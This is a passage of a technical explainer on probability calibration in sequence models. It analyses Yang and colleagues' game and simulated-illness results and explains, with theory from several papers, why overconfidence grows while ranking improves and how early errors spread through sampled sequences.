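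These conditions are mild and all concern the start of the sequence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on harder questions, such as the probability that someone who is ill in year 30 is alive in year 40.

### Coverage: calibration for the time until an event

Some questions are about when something will happen, such as how long a person will live or how soon a player will score. Each sampled sequence contains an answer, so 100 sequences give 100 possible times. To get a 90% interval, Yang and colleagues sort these times and remove the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. If the remaining survival times for one face run from 31 to 50 years, that range is the interval. They call it a confidence interval, but it is a prediction interval, since it is supposed to contain one person's actual time rather than an average.

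Coverage is the share of test cases in which the true time falls inside the interval. For 90% intervals it should be 90%. This is also a test of calibration, because the model gives each interval a 90% probability of containing the true time.

Like ECE, coverage can be perfect for a useless model. If we gave every person the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile of survival times in the whole population, it would contain the true time in 90% of cases but would be the same for a child and a 90-year-old. Coverage should therefore be reported with a measure of how informative the predictions are. Yang and colleagues use the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the true time and the mean of the 100 sampled times. They also report the average width of the intervals. They divide both by the average true time so that datasets with different time scales can be compared.

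### The learning curves

Yang and colleagues plotted all of these metrics on the test data at different epochs. They describe a trade-off for marginal probabilities, where higher AUC tends to come with higher ECE, and a similar pattern for conditional probabilities. For predictions of the time until an event, lower error comes with lower coverage. In most of the datasets, the models discriminated best towards the end of the 200 epochs.

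The intervals contain the true times less often as training continues, even though the predicted times get closer to the true ones. The sampled futures for each picture become more alike, and the intervals most likely narrow faster than the errors shrink.

These curves also make it hard to decide which epoch's model to keep. Someone who cares only about ranking would tend to pick a late one, while someone who needs trustworthy probabilities might prefer an earlier one. Yang and colleagues say that choosing a model is difficult because there are so many metrics.

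They also plot the Brier score and cross-entropy, but don't describe a trend in either. Both scores could rise or fall, depending on whether calibration error grows faster than refinement error shrinks.

We can infer from the final results on FaceMed, however, that test cross-entropy rose at some point during training, even though training minimised the same kind of loss on the training data. An untrained network usually has logits close to zero, so it gives the three states nearly equal probabilities and has a cross-entropy of about $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The trained models had a test cross-entropy of 1.69, worse than if they had given each state a probability of one third.

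In the games, giving all 19 values equal probability would produce a cross-entropy of $\ln 19$, or 2.94. The trained models had between 1.06 and 1.20, probably far below where they started. This drop is a weak achievement, because learning that most late entries are "end" would produce much of it. The final values also don't show whether cross-entropy was even lower at an earlier epoch.

### Test results for marginal and conditional probabilities

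The table gives results for the models without the logit penalty. In cells with two numbers, the first is for marginal probabilities and the second is for conditional ones.

| Dataset | ECE | AUC | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 0.0435 / 0.0590 | 0.867 / 0.889 | 1.06 / 0.90 | 0.125 / 0.139 |
| River Raid | 0.0583 / 0.0841 | 0.645 / 0.701 | 1.20 / 1.50 | 0.175 / 0.226 |
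| Bank Heist | 0.0559 / 0.0534 | 0.694 / 0.725 | 1.19 / 1.06 | 0.234 / 0.229 |
| H.E.R.O. | 0.0947 / 0.0993 | 0.679 / 0.706 | 1.13 / 1.03 | 0.126 / 0.120 |
| Road Runner | 0.0779 / 0.0870 | 0.691 / 0.679 | 1.16 / 1.28 | 0.158 / 0.169 |
| FaceMed | 0.1503 / 0.1488 | 0.753 / 0.753 | 1.69 / 1.64 | 0.346 / 0.347 |

Yang and colleagues call the discrimination strong on all datasets, meaning that the models rank cases much better than chance. That description fits Seaquest, but River Raid's AUC of 0.645 is not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

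AUC and ECE have no clear relationship across the datasets. Seaquest has the best AUC and the best ECE. FaceMed has the second-best AUC and by far the worst ECE. River Raid has the worst AUC and a fairly low ECE. The trade-off is between earlier and later versions of the same model, and a high AUC does not generally mean that a model is badly calibrated.

Conditioning makes almost no difference in FaceMed, as expected, because everyone in the simulation starts healthy and the condition that a person is healthy in the first year adds very little information. In the games, AUC is higher for the conditional probabilities in four out of five cases, and so is ECE. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the condition itself, because the conditional results cover a different set of test sequences and are noisier due to using fewer samples.

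The reported Brier scores are probably sums over the classes, although according to the paper's appendix they are averages. The squared errors of one prediction can add up to at most 2, so with 19 classes the average can't exceed 2/19, or about 0.105. All five games have higher scores than that.

### The largest errors come early

Yang and colleagues also plotted ECE entry by entry and found that miscalibration was particularly severe in the earlier entries, so the average ECE understates the problem there. Their reliability diagrams show overconfidence, which they attribute to overfitting, as in the single-outcome networks of Liu and colleagues.

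In FaceMed, for example, the correct probability that a 50-year-old is still healthy after one year's transition is 90%. Nothing in the photograph could improve on this, because the simulation uses only the person's age. A network that has memorised its training histories may still give one 50-year-old a probability close to 100% and another a much lower one. Yang and colleagues argue that errors in the first entries then spread through the rest of the sequence.

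Early entries also matter most in the games. Half a second into a Seaquest sequence, there is usually still something to predict. Five seconds in, the player has nearly always scored, so "end" is a safe guess.

### How far FaceMed's probabilities were from the truth

Because the true probabilities for FaceMed are known, Yang and colleagues could measure the model's error directly. The root mean squared difference between the estimated and true marginal probabilities was 0.185, so the estimates were typically off by roughly 18 percentage points.

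Sampling noise accounts for very little of the mean squared error of 0.034. With 100 samples, the standard error of a probability is at most 5 percentage points, which contributes at most 0.0025 to that error.

We can use the same number to split the Brier score, as before, into the squared distance from the true probabilities and a part that depends only on the data. If the scores are sums over the three states, and the error of 0.034 is an average over them, the squared distance is about 3 × 0.034 = 0.10. About 0.10 of FaceMed's Brier score of 0.35 then comes from wrong probabilities, and the remaining 0.25 would be there even for someone who knew everyone's age and the rules of the simulation. The split is approximate because Yang and colleagues average the error over the years only after taking the square root. But it shows why the Brier score can look unremarkable when the probabilities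 are poor, since most of the score comes from chance that no model could have predicted.

### Intervals that are far too narrow

The paper's most striking results are for the time until an event, where it reports width and error as multiples of the average true time.

| Dataset | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 34% | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| River Raid | 45% | 1.07 | 0.57 |
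| Bank Heist | 71% | 1.83 | 0.58 |
| H.E.R.O. | 23% | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Road Runner | 26% | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| FaceMed | 28% | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Intervals that should miss 10% of the time missed about 30% of the time in Bank Heist and nearly 80% of the time in H.E.R.O.

In FaceMed, the average survival time is 45 years, so the intervals were about 6 years wide and the average error was about 7 years. The intervals should have been about three times as wide. In the simulation, people can die only after 80, and by that age a person who started out much younger is about equally likely to be healthy or ill. From there, the transition rules give a 10% chance of dying in the first year and about a 95% chance of dying within 20 years. A correct 90% interval therefore has to span about 19 years, even if the model can determine the exact age from the photograph.

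The predicted times weren't bad. Their average error from a photograph was 7 years, and even someone who knew the exact age and predicted the average survival time would miss by nearly 5 years, because of the randomness after 80. The predictions were good enough for a user who wanted only a single best guess, but anyone who wanted to know how far to trust that guess would have been badly misled.

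The intervals were also about equally wide for near and distant events. Yang and colleagues take this as a further sign of miscalibration, since uncertainty should normally grow further ahead. I think this argument is stronger for the games than for FaceMed, where a 20-year-old's time of death is about as uncertain as a 60-year-old's once their ages are known.

Wider intervals usually had better coverage. Road Runner was an exception: its intervals were wider than River Raid's relative to the average time, but they contained the true time much less often. This may be because a few very wide intervals raised Road Runner's average width while many others were narrow.

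### What six datasets and one small network can support

The miscalibration is unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs, because the standard errors over the three runs are small. The largest for marginal ECE is 0.0048, on FaceMed, where the ECE is 0.15. It also appears in both simulated data with known probabilities and recordings of real people, so it isn't limited to one kind of sequence. This is good evidence that a sequence model can get better at discriminating while its probabilities get worse.

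The experiment is much weaker evidence about how common this is. Five of the six datasets come from the same collection, and they all have the same form, a screenshot followed by key presses. All the models share one architecture, and none are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The experiment also includes no larger versions of the same network, so it doesn't show whether size makes the problem better or worse.

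The learning curves also don't show that better discrimination causes worse calibration. Both change with the number of epochs, but they could have separate causes. A network might learn real patterns and memorise coincidences in the training data at the same time, in which case it could in principle learn the patterns without memorising the coincidences.

The differences between games are also hard to interpret, because Yang and colleagues trained H.E.R.O. with a learning rate five times as high as for the other games. H.E.R.O. has the highest ECE of the five games and the lowest coverage. This might be because its players are especially hard to model, or because the higher learning rate may have taken its model further through the same changes by the end of 200 epochs.

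## Why can discrimination improve while calibration decays?

Yang and colleagues trained their models on cross-entropy, a strictly proper score, so its expected value is lowest at the true probabilities, which are calibrated. Yet 200 epochs of lowering this loss produced badly overconfident models, because training lowers the average loss over a fixed set of past outcomes. This average approaches the expected loss as the data grow, but with limited data a large network can push it far below any loss it could achieve on new cases.

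### One outcome per input

The high-risk inputs in the earlier example have a 75% chance of the event. A model that can't tell these inputs apart gets its lowest training loss, 0.562, by predicting 0.75 for all of them. A network that memorises their outcomes, like those of the two patients with nearly identical scans, can bring the loss close to zero by predicting probabilities near 0 and 1. Each input comes with only one outcome, so no training example conflicts with these extreme probabilities.

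Calibration can decay while discrimination improves because the network trains on the same outcomes repeatedly. During the first epoch every outcome is new, so if one update raises the predicted risk of high-risk inputs too far, a similar input without the event soon lowers it. From the second epoch on, the network can reduce its training loss by memorizing individual outcomes, even though they are partly due to chance.

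### Direction and scale

Memorisation explains why the probabilities become extreme, but not why the ranking can improve at the same time. Logistic regression, the simplest model that turns logits into probabilities, helps explain this. It computes a single logit $z=w\cdot x$, a weighted sum of the input's features, and gives the event a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. We can write the weights as $w=s\,u$, where $u$ has length 1 and $s$ is a positive number. The direction $u$ determines which of two inputs gets the higher probability, and therefore the AUC, while the scale $s$ affects only how extreme the probabilities are.

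Let $m_i$ be the logit of case $i$ at scale 1, counted as positive if it favours the outcome that happened and as negative if it favours the other one. The average cross-entropy and its slope are then

$$L(s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-s m_i}\big),\qquad \frac{dL}{ds}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_i}{1+e^{s m_i}}.$$

Once the model fits every training label, every $m_i$ in the training data is positive. Every term of the slope is negative at every scale, so increasing the scale $s$ always lowers the training loss. In the test data some $m_i$ are negative, because even a perfect model can't predict which high-risk inputs won't have the event. The loss on those cases grows without limit as $s$ increases. Since $L$ is convex in $s$, the test loss has a single minimum, at a finite scale.

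The late checkpoint from the earlier example gave 0.95 to inputs with a true probability of 0.75. The correct logit is $\ln(0.75/0.25)=\ln 3\approx 1.10$, and the model's logit is $\ln(0.95/0.05)=\ln 19\approx 2.94$. Suppose the model has fitted all its training labels by using details peculiar to each training input, but can use only the real pattern on new inputs. If every logit has size $s$, the training loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. The test loss is $0.75\ln(1+e^{-s})+0.25\ln(1+e^{s})$, and its slope in $s$ is the model's probability minus 0.75.

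| Size of the logits | Stated probability for high-risk inputs | Training loss | Test loss | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.562 | 0.75 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.787 | 0.75 |
| 5.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.257 | 0.75 |

Raising the logit from 1.10 to 2.94 cuts the training loss by more than 80% and increases the test loss by 40%, while AUC stays the same. An optimisation procedure that uses only the training loss gets no signal to stop at 1.10.

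### How the logits grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to scale and direction in the long run. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The data are linearly separable if some choice of weights fits every training label. In that case, they proved, the weights after $t$ steps are

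$$w(t)=\hat w\,\ln t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is a fixed list of weights and the remainder $\rho(t)$ is small compared with $\ln t$. The scale therefore grows forever, but slowly.

The logit scale $s$ grows logarithmically because the loss flattens as $s$ increases. For a well-fitted case, the loss and the magnitude of its slope are both about $e^{-s}$, so the scale grows at a rate of $ds/dt\approx e^{-s}$. This gives $s\approx\ln t$ and a loss of about $1/t$. Late in training, doubling the logits therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

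The direction of the weights keeps changing too. Each case's influence shrinks exponentially with its logit, so the cases closest to the boundary between the two predicted outcomes soon dominate the updates. The weights turn towards the maximum-margin direction $\hat w$, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training cases. For almost all datasets, the gap between the weights' direction and $\hat w$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, far more slowly than the loss. The ranking of new cases can therefore still improve when the training loss is tiny and the scale is far too large.

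Soudry and colleagues found the same pattern in a convolutional network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images without weight regularization. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its last layer's weights doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although not steadily, while its cross-entropy on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They advise ignoring the rising loss and using the error rate to decide when to stop training, because in their view the model isn't getting worse. That is reasonable for someone who only needs to know what a picture shows, but the model is getting worse for someone who needs its probabilities.

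Their proof covers plain gradient descent on a linear model and extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as when just one layer is still changing. They also found that Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, led to a different direction.

### How easily a model can fit noise

The argument so far assumes that the model can fit every training label. With $n$ features and $n$ training cases, this is almost always possible, even if the labels are pure noise, because fitting the labels means solving $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns.

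Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated the exact ratio of features to cases at which labels become separable when the features follow a normal distribution. In large datasets this threshold is sharp. If the ratio is above it, the labels are almost certainly separable and the weights can grow forever. Otherwise they almost certainly aren't, and the training loss has a minimum at finite weights.

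If the labels are fair coin tosses unrelated to the features, the threshold is one half, so about 2,000 features are enough to fit 4,000 coin tosses perfectly. The threshold is lower if one outcome is much more common, falling to 0.255 when 90% of cases have the same outcome. In simulations of 4,000 cases with that imbalance, the switch happened between ratios of 0.24 and 0.28. A stronger relation between features and labels lowers the threshold further, because the real pattern already fits many of the labels.

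### Early learning, then memorisation

Liu and colleagues combined these results into a theory of how estimated probabilities change during training. In their model, the inputs are lists of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, and the true probability of the event is a logistic function of a weighted sum of them. Gradient descent on cross-entropy starts from random weights. The dataset is large, and the ratio $d/n$ of dimensions to training cases is roughly fixed. They prove two theorems:

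- **Early learning.** For an initial stretch of training, the mean squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities falls with every step.
- **Memorisation.** If $d/n$ is above a threshold, the estimates eventually collapse. In the limit of endless training, the model gives almost every input a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The early-learning proof relies on the starting weights being independent of the random part of the labels. That randomness therefore cancels on average in the first updates, and what remains moves the weights towards the true ones, so the error falls at first. Liu and colleagues then bound how quickly the error's slope can change, which shows that the error keeps falling for a while. Later, the weights depend on the particular labels in the dataset, so the randomness no longer cancels.

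The memorisation proof combines the results of the previous two subsections. Above Candès and Sur's threshold the training data are separable, so the weights grow without limit while their direction converges. If a new input's weighted sum in the final direction is positive, its logit goes to infinity and its probability to 1; if the sum is negative, the probability goes to 0. The only exceptions are inputs exactly on the boundary, where a random input falls with probability zero.

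The first theorem doesn't establish how long the improvement lasts, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. The second describes a limit that no real training run reaches, because the logits grow so slowly. Together they show that the probabilities must improve at first and fail in the end, but neither covers ranking, and whether AUC rises in the meantime depends on the problem.

### A control with fresh labels

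To test this in practice, Liu and colleagues simulated 500 cases with 500 features each, which is well above the threshold. Only the first feature affected the true probability. The model's estimates moved towards the true probabilities at first, then away from them, and collapsed to 0 or 1.

They then repeated the experiment, but at every training step they drew new outcomes for the same 500 inputs from the true probabilities, so an input with a 70% chance of the event had it in about 70% of the steps. This time the estimates converged to the true probabilities. Because the model, the inputs and the loss were the same in both runs, this is strong evidence that the collapse comes from reusing the same outcomes and not from cross-entropy itself.

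The same control helped deep networks. Liu and colleagues trained networks to estimate the risk of an invented disease from photographs of faces. The true risk depended only on age, and in one version it was the person's age divided by 100. For that version, a network trained on fixed outcomes and stopped early to limit overfitting had an ECE of 0.123, and its probabilities were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Drawing new outcomes at each epoch reduced ECE to 0.041 and the typical error to about 11 points. It brought the probabilities closer to the true risks in all five versions of the disease, although ECE rose slightly in one, from 0.062 to 0.064.

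Fresh outcomes didn't remove the error completely, probably because the photographs stayed the same. A network can learn the right risk for each training face without learning to judge the age of a new one. The control is possible only in a simulation, since drawing new outcomes requires knowing the true probabilities.

### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Researchers noticed this pattern in image classification before they had a theory of it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that the networks of their time were poorly calibrated, whereas a 2005 study had found smaller networks well calibrated. They tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Test error and test cross-entropy both dropped sharply when they cut the learning rate at epoch 250. Cross-entropy then began to rise, while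 error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

Guo and colleagues concluded that the network gained accuracy by sacrificing the quality of its probabilities. A slightly different reading, based on the scale and direction argument, is that the accuracy came from a better direction and much of the damage from too large a scale. A model can in principle have the better direction without the excessive scale. Temperature scaling, which their paper made popular, relies on this by shrinking the logits without changing which class ranks first.

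*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found that only misclassified images caused the rise in test cross-entropy. The average loss on correctly classified images was still falling after epoch 150. A growing logit scale should produce this pattern, since larger logits lower the loss wherever the model is right and raise it wherever the model is wrong. The paper calls the underlying growth of the weights "weight magnification".

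An image classifier could in principle be both certain and always right, but a forecaster of random outcomes can't. However good the forecaster becomes, scaling its logits too high increases its expected loss.

### The gap between training and test calibration

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measured calibration on both training and test data. Across many architectures, training ECE stayed close to zero throughout training, so the gap between training and test ECE accounted for nearly all of the miscalibration on test data. This calibration gap was also never larger than the gap between training and test error. They present both findings as empirical regularities that hold in most settings, but haven't proved either.

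Their main experiment trained a small vision transformer to tell cars from trucks. One model saw the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs, and another saw new images in every epoch, a million in total. With the fixed images, both training and test ECE were below 0.05 early on, even though test error was still above 20%. After about 1,000 batches, the model made most of its predictions with a probability of 0.9 or higher. Test error was still falling, but test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. With new images, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05.

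It makes sense that test ECE ends up near the test error. A model that is 100% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time is overconfident by 25 percentage points, which is its error rate. The late checkpoint's best yes-or-no predictions are wrong 25% of the time, so if its logits kept growing, its ECE would rise from 0.20 to a ceiling of 0.25.

The bound is less reassuring for forecasts than for image classification. An image classifier with plenty of data can get nearly everything right, which brings its test error close to its training error. When outcomes are random, test error can't fall below a certain level, so a network that memorises its training outcomes always has a large gap between its training and test error.

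### When a proper loss does give calibration

Unlimited data is neither necessary for calibration nor always enough. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if its expected loss cannot be lowered by a rule that adjusts each probability without looking at the input. Training therefore succeeds in calibrating a model when it reduces calibration error, defined earlier as the loss that the best recalibration would remove, to zero. A model can meet this condition even if its predictions carry very little information about the outcome.

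Real networks can't reproduce every conceivable rule, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for smooth ones. They allow only corrections that change no faster than the probability being corrected, and define the post-processing gap as the largest drop in the Brier score that such a correction can achieve. They measure miscalibration by smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that doesn't depend on bins, and show that

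$$(\text{smooth calibration error})^2\;\le\;\text{post-processing gap}\;\le\;2\times\text{smooth calibration error}.$$

The late checkpoint has a smooth calibration error of 0.09. Its post-processing gap is 0.04, equal to the calibration error in its Brier score. The gap lies between 0.008 and 0.18, as the theorem requires. The theorem guarantees good calibration when the gap is small and some miscalibration when it is large.

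Deep networks can usually represent a smooth correction, for example in an additional layer. Błasiok and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that training would normally produce any correction that noticeably lowers the loss. If so, this explains why Carrell and colleagues found such low ECE on the training data. But this applies only to corrections that lower the *training* loss. In the table above, shrinking the logits from 2.94 to 1.10 would reduce the test loss from 0.787 to 0.562 but increase the training loss from 0.051 to 0.288, so training makes the logits larger instead.

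Simple models can fail for the opposite reason. In one of the paper's examples, cases without the event have values of $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and cases with it have values spread evenly between −1 and 3. The two groups are equally common, so the true probability of the event is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can produce only a smooth S-shaped curve. Even with unlimited data, its best curve gives about 79% at $x=0.9$, where the true probability is 50%. A simple correction to its output would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't represent that correction.

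### Where the pattern should not appear

If reused outcomes and unchecked logits cause the problem, removing either should prevent it. Fresh data removes the reuse, and models stayed well calibrated both when Liu and colleagues resampled the labels and when Carrell and colleagues used a million images. Błasiok and colleagues expect language models that see most of their training text only once to be well calibrated too, because their training loss is nearly the same as their loss on new text.

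A model with little capacity relative to its data can't memorise outcomes either. Below Candès and Sur's threshold the weights stay finite, so the probabilities can't converge to 0 and 1, though they may still be somewhat overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that ECE grew substantially as they made their networks deeper or wider. But a model that is too simple can be miscalibrated for reasons unrelated to memorisation, as the S-shaped curve above shows.

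Strong regularisation limits the scale directly. A common form adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}s^2$ to the training loss, which penalises large weights. In the example with fitted labels, the scale that minimises this loss satisfies $\lambda s=1/(1+e^{s})$. A penalty strength of $\lambda=0.23$ gives a logit of 1.10 and the correct probability of 0.75. With $\lambda=0.017$ the logit is 2.94, and the model is as overconfident as the late checkpoint. A penalty above 0.23 would make it underconfident. Choosing the right value requires held-out data, because the training data don't determine it. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration kept improving as they strengthened weight decay well beyond the point of lowest error.

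Stopping early has a similar effect, because the weights start small and need time to grow. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ with those from a penalty of strength $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$. The match is loose but holds throughout training for a broad class of losses: the two sets of weights point within 45 degrees of each other, and the ratio of their lengths stays between about 0.6 and 3.4.

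Wu and colleagues also prove more about early stopping than Liu and colleagues do. In their setting, the true probabilities follow a logistic model and there are at least as many dimensions as training cases. With the right stopping time, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. Without stopping, the expected cross-entropy on new cases goes to infinity, and the mean squared error of the probabilities stays above a fixed positive number. However, the right stopping time depends on the true weights, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it without them.

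### Late training can damage discrimination too

Ranking doesn't necessarily improve late in training. When a model fits random labels, the noise changes the direction of its weights as well as their scale, and recalibration can't correct errors in direction.

Wu and colleagues study problems in which only a few features matter and the dimensions outnumber the $n$ training cases by a factor that grows with $\ln n$. They show that every model that fits all its training labels makes more errors than the best possible model, and that this excess shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving that lower bound requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Early stopping needs far less data for the same accuracy. In their simulation with 1,000 cases and 2,000 dimensions, cross-entropy and classification error on new cases were both low at a suitable stopping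 point, and both rose once the model began to fit every label.

This seems to contradict Soudry and colleagues, whose network kept getting more accurate for thousands of epochs. Label noise probably explains the difference. The labels in CIFAR-10 are nearly always correct, so the network still learns something about images when it fits the last few training examples. In Wu and colleagues' problems, the labels are partly random, and fitting the last few examples means learning that randomness.

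Yang and colleagues' data resemble the noisy case, yet in most of their datasets discrimination was best towards the end of training. Perhaps learning to recognise someone's age or the state of a game takes so many epochs that learning the real pattern was still improving the ranking faster than fitting the noise was worsening it. If so, AUC should fall with longer training, but 200 epochs were too few to test this.

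Accurate probabilities do guarantee good yes-or-no predictions. Wu and colleagues show that a model's error rate exceeds the lowest possible error rate by at most twice the root mean squared error of its probabilities. The reverse doesn't hold, since the late checkpoint makes the best possible yes-or-no predictions even though each of its probabilities is off by 20 points.

Overconfidence can also reduce AUC through sampling. Just as 100 sampled futures can't separate two very small risks, they can't separate a risk of 99.9% from one of 99.99%, even if the model itself ranks the two patients correctly.

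## How do errors early in a sequence affect later probabilities?

A sequence model samples each output based on its own earlier outputs, so an error in the probabilities for year 1 also changes the probabilities for year 2, year 10 and year 50.

Exposure bias is one way early errors can affect later probabilities, but errors can also spread without it. The model may sample the year-1 state with the wrong frequencies and then continue correctly from each state. Each sampled history is then plausible, but the histories appear in the wrong proportions.

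### A two-step example

Suppose a patient has a 75% chance of being ill in year 1. If she is ill in year 1, her chance of being ill in year 2 is 80%, and if she is healthy it is 20%. The marginal probability for year 2 is a sum over the possible states in year 1:

$$P(Y_2=\text{ill}\mid x)=\sum_b P(Y_1=b\mid x)\,P(Y_2=\text{ill}\mid Y_1=b,\,x)=0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.2=0.65.$$

A model can have the year-2 conditional probabilities exactly right but give a 95% chance of illness in year 1, like the overconfident late checkpoint. Sampling from it then gives a probability of illness in year 2 of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, which is 12 percentage points too high. With the true year-1 state supplied, as in teacher forcing, its year-2 cross-entropy would still be as low as any model could achieve.

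The error shrank from 20 points to 12 because year 2 depends only partly on year 1. When there are two states and the later conditional probabilities are exact, each step multiplies the error by the difference between the two conditional probabilities, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For FaceMed's simulated people between 40 and 80, the factor is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a 20-point error falls to about 7 points after five years and 2 points after ten. Errors about permanent states last longer. If a model predicts too many deaths in one year, later steps can't reverse those deaths, and the error remains until those people would have died anyway.

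Probabilities for later entries can be miscalibrated in sampled histories even when every next-entry prediction is calibrated. Suppose half of all patients have a 75% chance of being ill in year 1 and always stay in the same state in year 2, while the other half have a 25% chance and always switch. A model gives everyone a 50% chance for year 1, which is calibrated because half of all patients are ill that year. It then predicts year 2 perfectly when given the patient's true year 1 state. But when it samples the year 1 state instead, every patient has a 50% chance of being ill in year 2, while the true chance is 75% for everyone.

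Exact next-entry probabilities always give exact marginals, by the chain rule. Calibration is weaker because it allows errors that cancel across patients. In this example, the errors cancel in year 1 but add up in year 2.

### Rescaling the logits can change the ranking

The earlier argument about direction and scale relied on the fact that enlarging all the logits leaves a single event's AUC unchanged. For later entries of a sampled sequence, enlarging the logits can change the AUC, even with only two states. Patient A below is the patient from the first example.

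| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill in year 1 | 75% | 50% |
| Ill in year 2, if ill in year 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Ill in year 2, if healthy in year 1 | 20% | 50% |
| **Ill in year 2, true marginal** | 65% | 70% |
| Ill in year 2, year-1 logits × 2.68 | 77% | 70% |
| Ill in year 2, all logits × 2.68 | 93% | 75% |

Multiplying the logit by 2.68 turns a probability of 75% into 95%. B's year-1 probability stays at 50%, because the logit of 50% is zero. The year-1 order is correct at any scale. In year 2, B should rank above A, but overconfidence in year 1 alone is enough to reverse that order.

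With equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the AUC for year 2 would fall from 0.53 to 0.47, while the AUC for year 1 would stay at 0.63. Dividing all the logits in the last row by 2.68 would restore the correct order. Recalibrating a sequence model's next-entry probabilities can therefore improve or worsen its discrimination later in the sequence, so AUC has to be measured again afterwards.

### Penalising a single entry in Seaquest

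If errors spread forward, correcting the first entry should help more than correcting a later one. Yang and colleagues tested this on Seaquest with their logit penalty, which adds a multiple of the length of the logit vector, $\lambda_i\lVert \mathbf z_i\rVert_2$, to the training loss at entry $i$. They trained four versions of the model, each with the penalty at only one of the 200 entries. The first row shows the model without a penalty.

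| Penalised entry | ECE | AUC | Cross-entropy | Coverage of 90% intervals | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0435 | 0.867 | 1.06 | 34% | 0.74 |
| At 0 seconds | 0.0290 | 0.875 | 0.81 | 50% | 1.70 |
| At 3 seconds | 0.0424 | 0.871 | 1.02 | 36% | 0.71 |
| At 6 seconds | 0.0424 | 0.878 | 0.96 | 36% | 0.73 |
| At 9 seconds | 0.0409 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 36% | 0.74 |

Penalising the first entry cut ECE by a third and more than doubled the width of the intervals. Penalising a later entry had little effect on either. The first entry is clearly the best of the four places for the penalty, but coverage was still only 50% instead of 90%, and the relative error of the predicted times rose from 0.46 to 0.52.

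Yang and colleagues call this spread of improvement "calibration propagation". They also saw it in H.E.R.O., where a penalty on the first six entries (0.2 seconds of play) improved ECE up to about entry 150 (5 seconds).

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect calculated in the two-step example. By 3 seconds most Seaquest sequences have already ended, so a penalty there would do little whether or not errors spread. Penalising the entry at half a second would have been a harder test.

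The network also uses the same weights at every entry, so a penalty at one entry changes the predictions at all of them. The version with the penalty at 9 seconds shows this effect. Its cross-entropy was 0.95 instead of 1.06, even though almost every game had reached the next score long before then and sampling can't carry an improvement backwards in time. Some of the benefit of penalising the first entry probably also came through the shared weights. To separate the two effects, one could correct only the first-entry probabilities of a trained network during sampling.

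### A test for whole sequences

Marginal probabilities are easy to interpret when each entry has three or 19 possible values. Text is harder, because each entry is a token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands, and few people need the probability that token 400 is "the". Researchers who study language models have therefore used a different test, which compares two averages. If $\hat p$ is the model and $p^*$ is the true distribution of human text, these are

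$$H(\hat p)=\mathbb E_{\hat Y\sim\hat p}\big[-\ln\hat p(\hat Y)\big],\qquad \mathcal L(p^*\,\|\,\hat p)=\mathbb E_{Y\sim p^*}\big[-\ln\hat p(Y)\big].$$

A model's entropy measures how improbable its own samples are under the model, on average, and its log loss measures the same thing for real text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. If entropy is higher than log loss, the generated text is less predictable than it should be, and if entropy is lower, the text is too predictable.

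For a single event, a negative gap (entropy minus log loss) indicates overconfidence. On the high-risk inputs, for example, the late checkpoint has an entropy of 0.20 and a log loss of 0.79, so its loss is far higher than it would be if its predicted probabilities were correct.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, were the first to measure this gap in language models, and they found it in the opposite direction. They gave four models the start of a real text, let them continue for 700 words, and measured the entropy of the next-word distribution at the end. As perplexities, which are the exponentials of the average log loss or entropy per word, the results were:

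| Model and training text | On real text | On its own text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 (transformer), web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

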